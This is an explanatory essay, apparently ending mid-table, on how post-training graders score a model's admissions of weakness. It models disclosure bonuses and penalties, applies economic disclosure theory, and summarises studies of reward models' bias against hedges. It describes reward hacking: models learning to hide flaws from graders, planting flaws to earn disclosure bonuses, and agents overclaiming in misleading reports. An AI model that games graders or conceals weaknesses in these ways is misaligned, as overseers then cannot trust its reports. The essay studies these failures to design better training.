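# Should graders reward a model for admitting weaknesses in its own argument?

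## What graders score and what counts as admitting a weakness

Developers first train large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, on very large collections of writing to predict text. Further training, called post-training, then turns the model into an assistant. In much of post-training, the model writes an answer, a grader gives it a numerical score, and training adjusts the model to write more answers like those that scored well. The grader can be a person, a model that imitates people's preferences, or a general language model instructed to grade the answer.

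When a model points out a gap in its own argument, the argument often looks weaker, and a grader may mark it down for that. If this happens often enough, training makes the model less likely to point out gaps. Graders could reward admissions instead, but an admission takes little effort to write and doesn't fix the gap.

### How a score becomes behavior

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, describes the basic loop. Developers collect prompts that represent the work they want the model to do well. The model writes a batch of answers, and a grader scores or ranks them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the words in the better answers more likely. The loop repeats with the updated model. Unlike in imitation training, where the model is given good answers to copy, here it learns only from scores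 or rankings of its own answers, including the bad ones.

In the simplest version, the grader gives one score to the whole answer. If an answer with a frank caveat scores below a similar answer without one, the training update doesn't reflect why, and it makes the caveat less likely along with everything else in the lower-scoring answer. The model can learn to omit caveats this way without planning to deceive, as long as it sometimes includes them and sometimes doesn't, and the grader prefers answers without them with some consistency.

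Lambert calls reinforcement learning a very strong optimizer because it extracts any increase in reward the grader makes available. The score is a stand-in for quality, and past a certain point it can keep rising while quality falls. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grader's faults. Leaving out a weakness that the grader would not have found is a mild case. It is easy to overlook because every sentence in the answer may be true.

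### Three kinds of grader

The original graders were people, who are still used but are expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgment in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. Developers therefore collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers, and train a reward model on them. A reward model is a language model that gives an answer a higher score the more it resembles the answers people preferred.

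An AI judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers, at less than a cent per judgment. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgments are more consistent but more biased. If ten people disagree about whether a caveat weakens an argument, their differences partly cancel out, but a single AI judge with a slight bias against caveats applies it to every answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of training with several judges at once, notes that earlier work usually relied on one judge and treated the choice as an implementation detail.

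Judges often work from a rubric, a list of written criteria for the particular prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which applied the method to medicine and science, a language model wrote 7 to 20 items for each prompt, working from a reference answer, and labeled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out how such a list becomes one number. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge marks $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds for the answer and $g_k = 0$ if it does not. The reward is

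$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. An answer earns points for the good things it does and for the bad things it avoids. Anything the list leaves out earns nothing directly, though it can still color the judge's reading of the items that are there.

### A congestion charge, argued three ways

Suppose a city council asks a model whether to charge drivers for entering the center at peak hours, and the model argues for the charge. Its traffic forecast relies on one study, done in another city. This information is available to the model because the study is the only one its search found, and the search results are still in its working text. It could write any of three answers (the figures are invented for illustration). The first doesn't mention the study.

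> The city should adopt a congestion charge. It will cut traffic in the center by 18 percent, and the revenue will pay for more frequent buses.

Another hedges.

> The city should probably adopt a congestion charge. It might cut traffic in the center by roughly 18 percent, although forecasts are always uncertain, and the revenue could pay for more frequent buses.

The last names the flaw.

> The city should adopt a congestion charge. I expect it to cut traffic in the center by 18 percent, and the revenue will pay for more frequent buses. The 18 percent comes from a single study of another city, and I found nothing that tests whether drivers here would respond the same way.

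All the versions have the same recommendation and evidence, but only the last points to steps the council could take, such as commissioning a local survey or starting with a trial. Readers of the hedged version will have some doubt but won't know what specifically to question.

An AI judge could score these versions with a small rubric: 5 points for a clear recommendation with reasons, 3 for putting a figure on the traffic effect, and a pitfall worth −2 for failing to mention that the forecast comes from elsewhere. The version that names the flaw scores 10 out of 10, or 1.0. The silent version scores 0.8, and so does the hedged one if the judge still finds its recommendation clear. Without the pitfall, the silent version also scores 1.0, so leaving out the flaw doesn't lower its score.

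Lambert reprints a prompt for generating science rubrics that includes a criterion of this sort, a sample pitfall that penalizes an answer for applying conservation of energy without mentioning that it neglects friction. The prompt allows pitfalls a weight of only −1 or −2, while other items can be worth as much as 5. A larger difficulty is that the rubric's author has to anticipate the weak premise. The author can find the friction premise in a physics textbook, but for the congestion charge would need to know which studies the model had found.

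### Five things that pass for an admission

A *hedge* is wording that signals doubt without saying what is wrong. Readers disagree about how much doubt it signals. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how much confidence various sentences conveyed, on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" from 45 to 65. They also disagreed about a flat statement of where two people first met, rating it from 70 to 85.

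A *refusal to answer* withholds the conclusion. The council would read that the model cannot say whether a charge is a good idea. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. That ranking works for questions with a known answer, but it is harder to apply to an argument whose conclusion may be right but is poorly supported.

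A *numerical confidence* expresses doubt on a scale, as in "I am 70 percent sure that traffic will fall by at least a tenth." There is some evidence that models produce these ratings differently from hedges in words. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short logic stories whose clues either settled which box held a pencil or left two boxes possible. When two boxes were possible, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases if it could choose between words like "is" and "might", 27 percent if it could say "I don't know", and 80 percent if it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

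The researchers then amplified 20 internal features that drive expressions of uncertainty. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in the wording condition and 30 of 82 in the "I don't know" condition, but only 1 of 241 in the numerical one. They tested only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and larger models may well do better. Still, rewarding one form of doubt won't necessarily improve the others.

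A *disclosed weakness* is a specific flaw, gap or untested premise that the author points out in the argument. The single study is one example. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a similar case in its sample answers to a hard mathematics problem. One answer is wrong but identifies an uncertain assumption, and the Spec labels it as having "minor issues". A confident answer with the same kind of error counts as a violation, as does replying that the question is too hard. Disclosure therefore improves the rating of a wrong answer, but not to that of a right one.

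A *report of one's own misconduct* concerns what the author did. Suppose the model never opened the study and took the 18 percent from a news summary. The figure might be accurate and the argument good, but the council would still want to know. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that uses such reports. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession, about how well it followed its instructions, and training rewards the confession only for honesty. Misconduct and weaknesses in the argument can overlap. For example, a model that found two studies and cited only the more favorable one has done something wrong and left a gap in its argument.

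### Candor is not calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often one turns out to be right. A forecaster who says "70 percent" on a hundred occasions and is right on about seventy of them is well calibrated. Candor is volunteering the weaknesses one knows of, in proportion to their importance. A model can be calibrated without being candid if it attaches an accurate 70 percent to its traffic forecast but never mentions the single study behind it. It can also describe the study in full and still be far too sure of the result. A model that lists the study eleventh among fifteen otherwise trivial caveats has disclosed it but has not been candid, because the list doesn't reflect the study's importance.

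In describing the character it wants its model Claude to have, Anthropic lists "calibrated" and "forthright" as separate parts of honesty. It describes the duty to volunteer information as weak, because other considerations can outweigh it, and the duty not to deceive as stronger. But it also counts selective emphasis as a form of deception, so silence about a decisive weakness could breach the stronger duty. OpenAI describes deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as "lying by omission". Learning where an 18 percent forecast came from would surely change the council's view of it.

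What the user asked for also matters. Anthropic does not regard a persuasive essay written on request as a sincere assertion, although the model may add a caveat. When a user requests an argument for three-story height limits in a Model Spec example, the sample response simply makes the argument. The council asked for advice, but if it had asked for the best possible case for a congestion charge, the silent version would be acceptable under either document.

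### Two opening positions

One position is that a grader should score only the quality of the case, because admitting that a forecast rests on one study adds no evidence. A model that looked for better evidence has served the council better than one that apologized for lacking it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay that criticizes models for overselling their work, concedes a similar point about skipped work. A model that skips part of a task and notes the omission has done much better than one that keeps quiet, but it has still misbehaved if it had no good reason for skipping that part.

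Rewarding admissions also encourages empty ones. To keep a model from gaming the judge by hedging everything, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, counts words such as "possibly", "might" and "roughly". Each one beyond a free allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five excess hedges cut it to about 0.607 of its original value. This is a sensible defense against vagueness, but it has little bearing on disclosed weaknesses, since the version of the congestion argument that names its flaw contains none of those words. A better argument against a separate reward is that quality already includes candor. A case that hides its weakest premise is worse, and a competent grader will mark it down without any special bonus for admissions.

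The opposing position starts from the graders that developers actually have. A grader who does not know the traffic literature will prefer a firm forecast to one that admits a gap, and thousands of such comparisons teach a model to conceal weaknesses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models already have a similar bias, since it found that they score blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Redwood Research tentatively traces overselling to the same source, guessing that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning the omission.

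On this view, admitting a weakness helps the grader, a benefit the first position overlooks. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, point out that checking one fault a model has named is easier than searching an answer for every fault it might contain. Disclosing a weakness can make the score more accurate, even though it doesn't make the argument stronger.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which weaknesses the grader can find unaided. Scoring the case alone works well if the grader would have noticed the reliance on a single study anyway, because the model then gains nothing by not mentioning it. Otherwise, a score for "the quality of the case" in practice measures how good the case looks.

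That is why the question matters most for work that is hard to check. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's result with it, however confident the prose. Tests do the same for computer code, but less reliably, since a model can sometimes pass them without solving the problem. *Judging the Judges* notes that open-ended fields such as medicine and science lack such checks, and AI judges with rubrics are used instead. Long tasks are also hard to check, even when the facts are on record, because few graders retrace every step. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that most runs in which a model had left required files unread ended in a misleading report. A policy argument is harder still, because properly checking the 18 percent figure would take a year or two of traffic counts after the charge begins, and the grader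 has to give its score long before then.

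## When admitting a weakness costs reward

Suppose the model that argues for a congestion charge mentions its single study in some answers and leaves it out of others. Training favors whichever kind of answer scores better on average. With a few symbols, we can work out which kind scores better and what a grader would have to change to reverse the result.

### What silence and disclosure earn

Let $S$ be the score of an argument with no flaws, and let $L$ be the number of points a flaw costs once the grader knows about it. If the model keeps quiet about the flaw, the grader still finds it with probability $p$. If the model discloses it, the grader knows for certain but may add a bonus $b$ for the disclosure. The average scores are

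$$\text{silence: } S - pL \qquad\qquad \text{disclosure: } S - L + b$$

so disclosure does at least as well as silence when

$$b \ge (1-p)L$$

The right-hand side is the loss that the model avoids, on average, by keeping quiet.

With the invented values $S = 10$, $L = 3$ and $p = 0.3$, the grader notices in three cases out of ten that the silent answer relies on one study and gives it 7. In the other seven cases it gives 10, so the silent answer averages 9.1. An answer that admits relying on one study always gets 7, so it needs a bonus of at least 2.1 to match that average.

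The probability $p$ depends on the flaw as well as on the grader. The same AI judge might catch nine in ten arithmetic slips but only one in twenty unrepresentative studies. With $L = 3$ in both cases, the bonus would have to be 0.3 for the slips and 2.85, almost the whole loss, for the studies. A grader that caught every flaw would need no bonus and could safely score the case alone.

Some graders also mark down the admission itself, apart from the flaw it reveals. If they take off a further $c$ points for it, the bonus has to offset those too, and the condition becomes $b \ge (1-p)L + c$. With $c = 0.5$, the required bonus rises from 2.1 to 2.6.

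### When the bonus is too large

A bonus larger than $L$ creates a different problem, because the model can score higher by adding a flaw and admitting it. At $b = 3.5$, an argument that admits its flaw scores 10.5, while a flawless argument scores 10. The model could add a flaw without making anything up. If its search had found a second study that supported the first, it could cite only one of them and then admit that the forecast rests on a single study.

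In the example, the bonus therefore has to be between 2.1 and 3. In general it has to be between $(1-p)L$ and $L$, a range only $pL$ wide. That is 0.9 points when the grader finds three hidden flaws in ten, but 0.15 points when it finds one in twenty. The bonus is therefore hardest to set for flaws the grader rarely finds, which is where a bonus is most needed.

A fixed bonus also fails when flaws differ in size. A bonus of 2.5 works for the single study. But if a minor flaw carries a deduction of only 1 point, admitting it brings the score to 11.5, so the model gains by planting it. For a serious flaw with a 6-point deduction, the bonus is too small, because the model needs at least 4.2 to admit the flaw. The grader could instead refund a share of each deduction, somewhere between 70 and 100 percent when $p = 0.3$. As long as the grader bases the deduction and the refund on the same estimate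 of the flaw's seriousness, planting a flaw never raises the score, even if the estimate is wrong. If one rubric item sets the deduction and an unrelated item sets the bonus for disclosure, the bonus can exceed the deduction for some flaws, and training will tend to steer the model toward those flaws.

A similar problem arose with other bonuses in a training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning. The reward was a sum of components, some of which gave points for desirable behavior whether or not the answer was right. The agent learned to collect those points without getting more answers right, and at step 1302 its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. According to the guide, changing the components' weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere, because the fault lay in rewarding each component independently. The guide's solution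 is to reward good behavior only when the final answer is correct.

That solution would be hard to apply to admissions because it needs an answer key, which a policy argument doesn't have. It would also withhold the bonus whenever the answer was wrong, which is when readers most need to hear about the flaw. If the grader instead gives back fewer points for admitting a flaw than it deducts for the flaw itself, the model gains nothing by planting one, and neither drawback applies.

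A bonus can also reward a model for admitting flaws that don't exist. If the grader adds $b$ for an invented weakness and deducts nothing, the score is $S + b$, which is higher than the score for any honest option. Some training schemes therefore have a verifier check the model's self-critique before rewarding it.

### A penalty for hidden flaws

Graders can also make silence more expensive. Suppose a hidden flaw that the grader finds costs an extra $k$ points on top of $L$. Silence now averages $S - p(L + k)$, and disclosure does at least as well when

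$$b + pk \ge (1-p)L$$

With $k = 5$, the silent answer drops to $10 - 0.3 \times 8 = 7.6$, and the bonus needed to match it falls from 2.1 to 0.6. The upper limit stays at 3 because the penalty never applies to an admitted flaw, so the grader has much more room for error. At $k = 7$, no bonus is needed.

The same inequality appears in the economics of law enforcement. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) considers people who can report their own offenses, such as a firm that has released a pollutant. Those who report pay a fine $r$. The authority examines the others with probability $p$ and fines them $s$ if it finds an offense. Offenders report only if $r \le ps$. For a model with a flaw in its argument, the penalty for admitting it is $r = L - b$ and the penalty for being caught hiding it is $s = L + k$, which gives the condition above.

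Their main result suggests that a small bonus for admitting flaws need not encourage them. If the authority sets $r$ equal to $ps$ or slightly below it, offenders come forward, but offending doesn't become more attractive, because the expected penalty is about the same as before. The authority also saves the expense of examining everyone who reports. In the congestion example without a penalty, a hidden flaw loses the model only 0.9 points on average. With a bonus of 2.1, an admitted flaw also loses it 0.9 points, so the model has no more reason to be careless than before. A bonus above 2.1 would make the loss from a flaw smaller.

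Kaplow and Shavell also show that the authority should set $s$ as high as it can, since a larger fine lets it examine fewer people. A grader has less freedom to raise the penalty. With $p = 0.05$, the penalty would have to be $k = 57$ to replace the bonus entirely, on a scale where a perfect argument earns 10. Actual rubrics may allow only much smaller penalties. The science prompt that Lambert reprints limits pitfalls to 2 points, and with $k = 2$ and $p = 0.3$ the grader would still have to offer a bonus of 1.5.

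The grader can also penalize a model that hid nothing. Examinations in Kaplow and Shavell's basic model are always accurate, but an AI judge sometimes sees a flaw that isn't there. If it does so in 5 percent of flawless arguments, with $L + k = 8$, those arguments lose 0.4 points on average. Even when the flaw is real, the judge usually can't tell whether the model knew about it. Penalizing a model for flaws it didn't know about has some value, because it pushes the model to look harder for its own mistakes. But it also encourages the model to list every weakness it can think of, since fifteen vague caveats could help it avoid an 8-point loss. The grader would have to deduct points for trivial or false items as well. Another option is to take admissions out of the sum and score them separately from the answer, as the confessions method does.

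### Repaired, admitted, hidden

The table below shows what each way of handling the single study earns under four scoring schemes, all with $S = 10$, $L = 3$ and $p = 0.3$. In a repaired argument, the model has fixed the flaw, for instance by finding good evidence from similar cities.

| Scheme | Repaired | Admitted | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no penalty | 10 | 7 | 9.1 |
| Bonus of 2.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
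| Bonus of 3.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Bonus of 1, penalty of 5 | 10 | 8 | 7.6 |

The second and fourth schemes rank the three outcomes correctly. A repaired flaw should score highest because the repair gives the council a better argument, while an admission only shows it where the argument is weak. An admitted flaw should score above a hidden one because the council can act on it.

The gaps between the scores also matter, because repairing a flaw can take more searches or make the answer longer, which the grader may like less. If these drawbacks amount to one point, the model gains nothing from repairing the flaw under the 2.5-point bonus, since admitting it loses only half a point. Under the scheme with the penalty, repair still comes out a point ahead. This is a reason to combine a modest bonus with a penalty where the grader can detect hidden flaws often enough, and to keep the bonus close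 to the minimum where it can't.

A model can't fix every flaw in its argument. If nobody has measured how this city's drivers respond to charges, the model can't find that evidence by searching, and the best answer admits the gap. Without a bonus or penalty, the model still scores 2.1 points more by hiding the gap.

### Why a skeptical buyer hears everything

The calculations so far assume that the grader treats an answer that admits no weaknesses as flawless unless it finds one. The grader could instead count that silence against the answer. In 1981 two economists found that buyers who treat a seller's silence this way can force full disclosure without offering a bonus for it.

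Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a seller of boxes of apples. A box can hold from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" reasons that a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven", and concludes that there are exactly six. A buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. Any seller who has apples therefore does best to reveal the number.

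Economists call this *unraveling*. Sellers with full boxes disclose their count first, since being grouped with the others can only lower their price. The best remaining boxes then hold 99 apples, so their sellers have the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the empty boxes.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold any piece of data about a product but can't misreport it. The salesman can always disclose everything, so the buyer's opinion of the product is never lower than the full data justify. A buyer who understands how salesmen behave is also right on average, so the opinion can't be too high in some cases without being too low in others. It must therefore match the full data every time, which means the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

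A grader as skeptical as these buyers would assume that an argument has the worst weakness consistent with what the model wrote. The congestion argument that omits the study would then score no more than 7, and the model would lose nothing by mentioning the study.

Milgrom noted that this result assumes the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can tell when the salesman is concealing something. He also examined a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, say five out of twenty. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the five most favorable facts, and the buyer assumes that the other fifteen are no better than the worst of those five. The buyer isn't fooled, but never learns how bad the other fifteen are. A grader with time for only a short argument is in much the same position.

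### When silence can pass for ignorance

Unraveling breaks down if the audience can't tell whether a silent sender knows anything. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. Admitting a flaw is similar because it changes the score but not the argument. One of his explanations is that managers sometimes have no information and can't prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one with no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as a common theme of later work, which extends the idea to senders with many separate pieces of evidence.

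Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea further and found that the result is partial disclosure. Managers release news above some threshold and withhold the rest. Let $x$ be the true value, $\mu$ its average, $F(x)$ the probability that the value is $x$ or less, and $q$ the probability that the sender knows nothing. The threshold $\tau$ then satisfies

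$$q(\mu - \tau) = (1-q)\int_{-\infty}^{\tau} F(x)\,dx$$

The left side reflects the ignorant senders, whose average quality makes silence look better, and the right side reflects the informed senders with something to hide, who make it look worse. At the threshold, a sender gets the same price whether they speak or stay silent.

Suppose arguments deserve scores spread evenly between 0 and 10. If half the models don't know how good their arguments are, the informed ones don't admit weaknesses whenever the deserved score is below about 4.1. If one in ten doesn't know, the threshold is 2.4, and if one in a hundred doesn't, it is still 0.9. So even a small share of uninformed models lets a good many informed ones conceal their weaknesses, and those are the models with the worst arguments.

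Disclosure costs can have a similar effect. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats ignorance as a special case of cost, in which disclosure is free for some senders and infinitely costly for the rest. Between these extremes, each sender faces a cost that only they know. Silence again looks better than it should, because the audience can't tell whether the sender has bad news or a high cost.

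How much a cost reduces disclosure depends on what a silent sender might be hiding. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies senders whose information differs in age, and finds that under certain conditions any positive cost of proving its age prevents full disclosure. Beyond a certain age, a slightly fresher report is worth too little extra to justify the cost of proving it. By contrast, Bertomeu and colleagues find that full disclosure can survive moderate costs when disastrous values are common enough, because observers then judge silence very harshly. They also estimated their model on managers' earnings forecasts and found that managers volunteer a substantial amount of bad news. Differences in private costs can explain this, while the classic models rule it out.

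### A laboratory test

Even when an audience knows that the sender has the information and can disclose it for free, it may not be skeptical enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or send nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for more accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses.

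If unraveling were complete, senders would report every number from 2 up and receivers would treat silence as a 1. In practice, senders disclosed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence, which rewards concealment. Suppose senders withheld only ones and twos, equally often. A silent sender's number would average 1.5, so a receiver who guessed 2.5 would be a full point too high, and a sender with a 2 would gain half a point by hiding it.

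The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Jin and colleagues found the excess trust among receivers who didn't get repeated feedback. People who grade policy arguments are in a similar position, because they seldom find out later which weaknesses an answer left out.

### How far graders resemble these buyers

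Grossman assumes that a seller can't lie, but a model could write that three further studies support the forecast when it has found none. If the sources are available, a grader can check a specific claim like that one, or a specific admitted flaw, so the assumption holds reasonably well. It doesn't hold for vague statements such as "Forecasts are always uncertain." Grossman makes the same distinction, noting that a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too imprecise to verify.

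Graders also tend to lack the buyers' skepticism. If the people whose comparisons trained a reward model overrated arguments that left out their weaknesses, the reward model will probably overrate them too. Developers can instruct an AI judge to treat missing limitations as a bad sign, but the judge still has to identify which limitations an argument should have mentioned.

Another difference is that in Milgrom's equilibrium, buyers' beliefs have to match what salesmen do, whereas a reward model that developers leave unchanged during training can't adjust as behavior changes. At the start, a missing caveat may usually mean that the model being trained noticed no problem. As training makes caveats rarer, a missing caveat more often means that the model left out a flaw it knew about, but the score stays the same. Developers could correct for this by retraining the reward model on newer answers,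 provided that the people who compare those answers can find the hidden flaws.

But a grader can be too skeptical. If it assumes that every argument that admits no flaws hides a 3-point flaw, a flawless argument scores 7, the same as one that admits such a flaw, so the model has no reason to fix the flaw. Apple sellers don't face this problem, because they can prove that a box is full. A model can show that it has fixed one flaw, for example by citing a second study, but it can't prove that no others remain.

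The assumption that the sender is informed holds only for some flaws. In the congestion example, a grader who reads the model's search results can see that it found only one study, and can rule out ignorance as the reason the model didn't mention this. Giving graders access to search logs and working text therefore raises $p$ and justifies treating silence as concealment. But if a mistaken assumption leaves no trace in the working text, the grader still can't tell whether the model knew about it.

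## How reward models and AI judges score hedged answers

Researchers have measured something close to $c$, the points a grader deducts for an admission itself, by adding a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" to an otherwise unchanged answer and comparing the two scores. Both versions state the same facts, so any difference comes from the expression of doubt.

These experiments test vague hedges rather than disclosed weaknesses, and a grader could treat the two quite differently. The results are only a rough guide to $c$ for a disclosed flaw, but they show whether graders penalize doubt even when the answer is wrong and doubt is justified.

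### Five reward models and one hedge

*One Bias After Another* tested five publicly available reward models: three from the developer Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from the OpenAssistant project. One of the Skywork models, Skywork-Llama-8B, led RewardBench 2, a general benchmark of how well reward models pick the better answer.

The models scored answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each answer came in two forms. For a question about the capital of Australia, the right answer would read "The answer is Canberra" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra". A wrong answer would put Sydney into the same two sentences. Let $r$ be the reward, $C$ a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ the added uncertainty. A reward model that can tell right from wrong on the task should then follow the order

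$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

Canberra should beat Sydney however either is worded. Doubt should lower the score for Canberra and raise it for Sydney.

This order gives a model a reason to hedge only when it is unsure. Suppose a grader gives 10 to a direct right answer, 8 to a hedged right one, 3 to a hedged wrong one and 0 to a direct wrong one (invented values), and the model is right with probability $a$. A direct answer averages $10a$ and a hedged one $8a + 3(1-a)$, so hedging scores higher when $a$ is below 0.6. If the grader instead gives 3 to the direct wrong answer and 0 to the hedged wrong one, the direct answer averages $10a + 3(1-a)$ and the hedged one $8a$, so hedging scores lower at every value of $a$.

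All five reward models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged ones. Each was tested on four sets of questions, and in nineteen of the twenty combinations of model and question set, the hedged wrong answer scored higher in only 0.7 to 38.9 percent of cases. The exception was the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where the hedged version scored higher 62.6 percent of the time.

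When two answers are identical except for a hedge, even a tiny difference in score decides the comparison, so a lopsided percentage doesn't by itself mean a large penalty. A harder test compares a hedged right answer with a direct wrong one, because the penalty for hedging then has to outweigh the difference between right and wrong. Adding the hedge reduced by an average of 22.6 percentage points the share of questions on which the reward models picked the right answer. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time.

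The preference for directness also barely depended on whether the reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct right answer above its hedged version in 99.7 percent of cases when it could tell the right answer from a wrong one, and in 98.6 percent when it couldn't. A grader that used its own uncertainty would penalize hedges much less in the second group.

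### Removing the hedge from the score

The researchers also tried to repair the reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last step converts them into a single score. The repair changes the activations just before that step.

First, the researchers feed in pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge, from about 500 questions for most of the question sets. They average the activations of the hedged answers, $\bar{h}_{U}$, and those of the direct answers, $\bar{h}_{D}$. The difference between the averages points in the direction that represents hedging, and they scale it to length one:

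$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{U} - \bar{h}_{D}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{U} - \bar{h}_{D} \rVert}$$

For every new answer with activations $h$, they then calculate how far $h$ extends in that direction and subtract that part:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Here it is 1, which removes the component completely. For example, if activations had only two numbers and $v$ were $(1, 0)$, an answer at $(3, 5)$ would move to $(0, 5)$. The reward model then scores $h'$ as usual.

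The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the right answer was hedged, and its general accuracy on RewardBench 2, before and after the repair.

| Reward model | Loss from hedge, before | Loss from hedge, after | RewardBench 2, before | RewardBench 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 26.4 | 24.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
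| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| Allen Institute Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 89.4 | 89.3 |

The loss nearly disappeared, and general accuracy barely changed except in the oldest model. The repaired models' preferences also depended more on whether they could identify the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the direct right answer 65.4 percent of the time when it could identify that answer, and 33.7 percent when it couldn't.

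But the repaired models still don't rank answers in the ideal order. Even when they could identify the right answer, they scored the hedged version above the direct one in roughly 25 to 45 percent of cases. A model trained on those scores might lose little reward by hedging everything, but this is a guess, because the researchers only measured scores and didn't train an assistant with the repaired models.

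They also built the correction from the same phrase they used in the main tests, which made those tests easier to pass. To check whether it carried over to other wording, they looked at ordinary answers from RewardBench 2 on which the original and repaired models disagreed. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, rated the answers that the repaired models preferred as expressing significantly more uncertainty. The correction therefore affects more than one phrase, but this check didn't measure whether the added uncertainty was appropriate.

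The same method did not fix reward models' bias toward answers that agree with the user. The researchers couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. The bias against hedges seems simpler, and a developer who knows about it can remove most of it with little effort.

### What the earlier studies found

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave the OpenAssistant reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings received an average reward of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. None of the openings named a city, so the scores reflect only the wording.

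The same OpenAssistant model lost only 9.4 points in the later test, but it already often failed to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it had less accuracy to lose. Its small loss therefore doesn't show that it was the fairest of the five. The more capable reward models that followed it lost more.

Zhou and colleagues also compared language models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text used more doubtful than confident expressions, while models trained on human feedback did the reverse. This would be expected if the models had been trained to score well with a grader that penalizes doubt, but the stages also differ in other ways.

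*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a related bias by attaching confidence scores to otherwise identical responses. Reward models favored the higher score whether people had chosen or rejected the response.

*One Bias After Another* repeated this test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". It measured how strongly a reward model's preference for a higher label on the right answer correlated with whether the model had picked that answer itself. The correlation was close to zero for the OpenAssistant model and 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest of the five models. Removing the directions that represent the labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B's response to the labels apparently contained some information about whether it had picked the right answer, and the full correction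 removed it. At half strength, the correction left that model's correlation at 0.35.

AI judges had the same problem. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that includes 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be marked, and had to say whether that answer was correct. The researchers used GPT-4o to add common expressions of doubt or confidence, and people checked that the results read naturally. The table gives the percentage of verdicts on GPT-4's answers that agreed with human labels.

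| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 67.9 | 76.2 |
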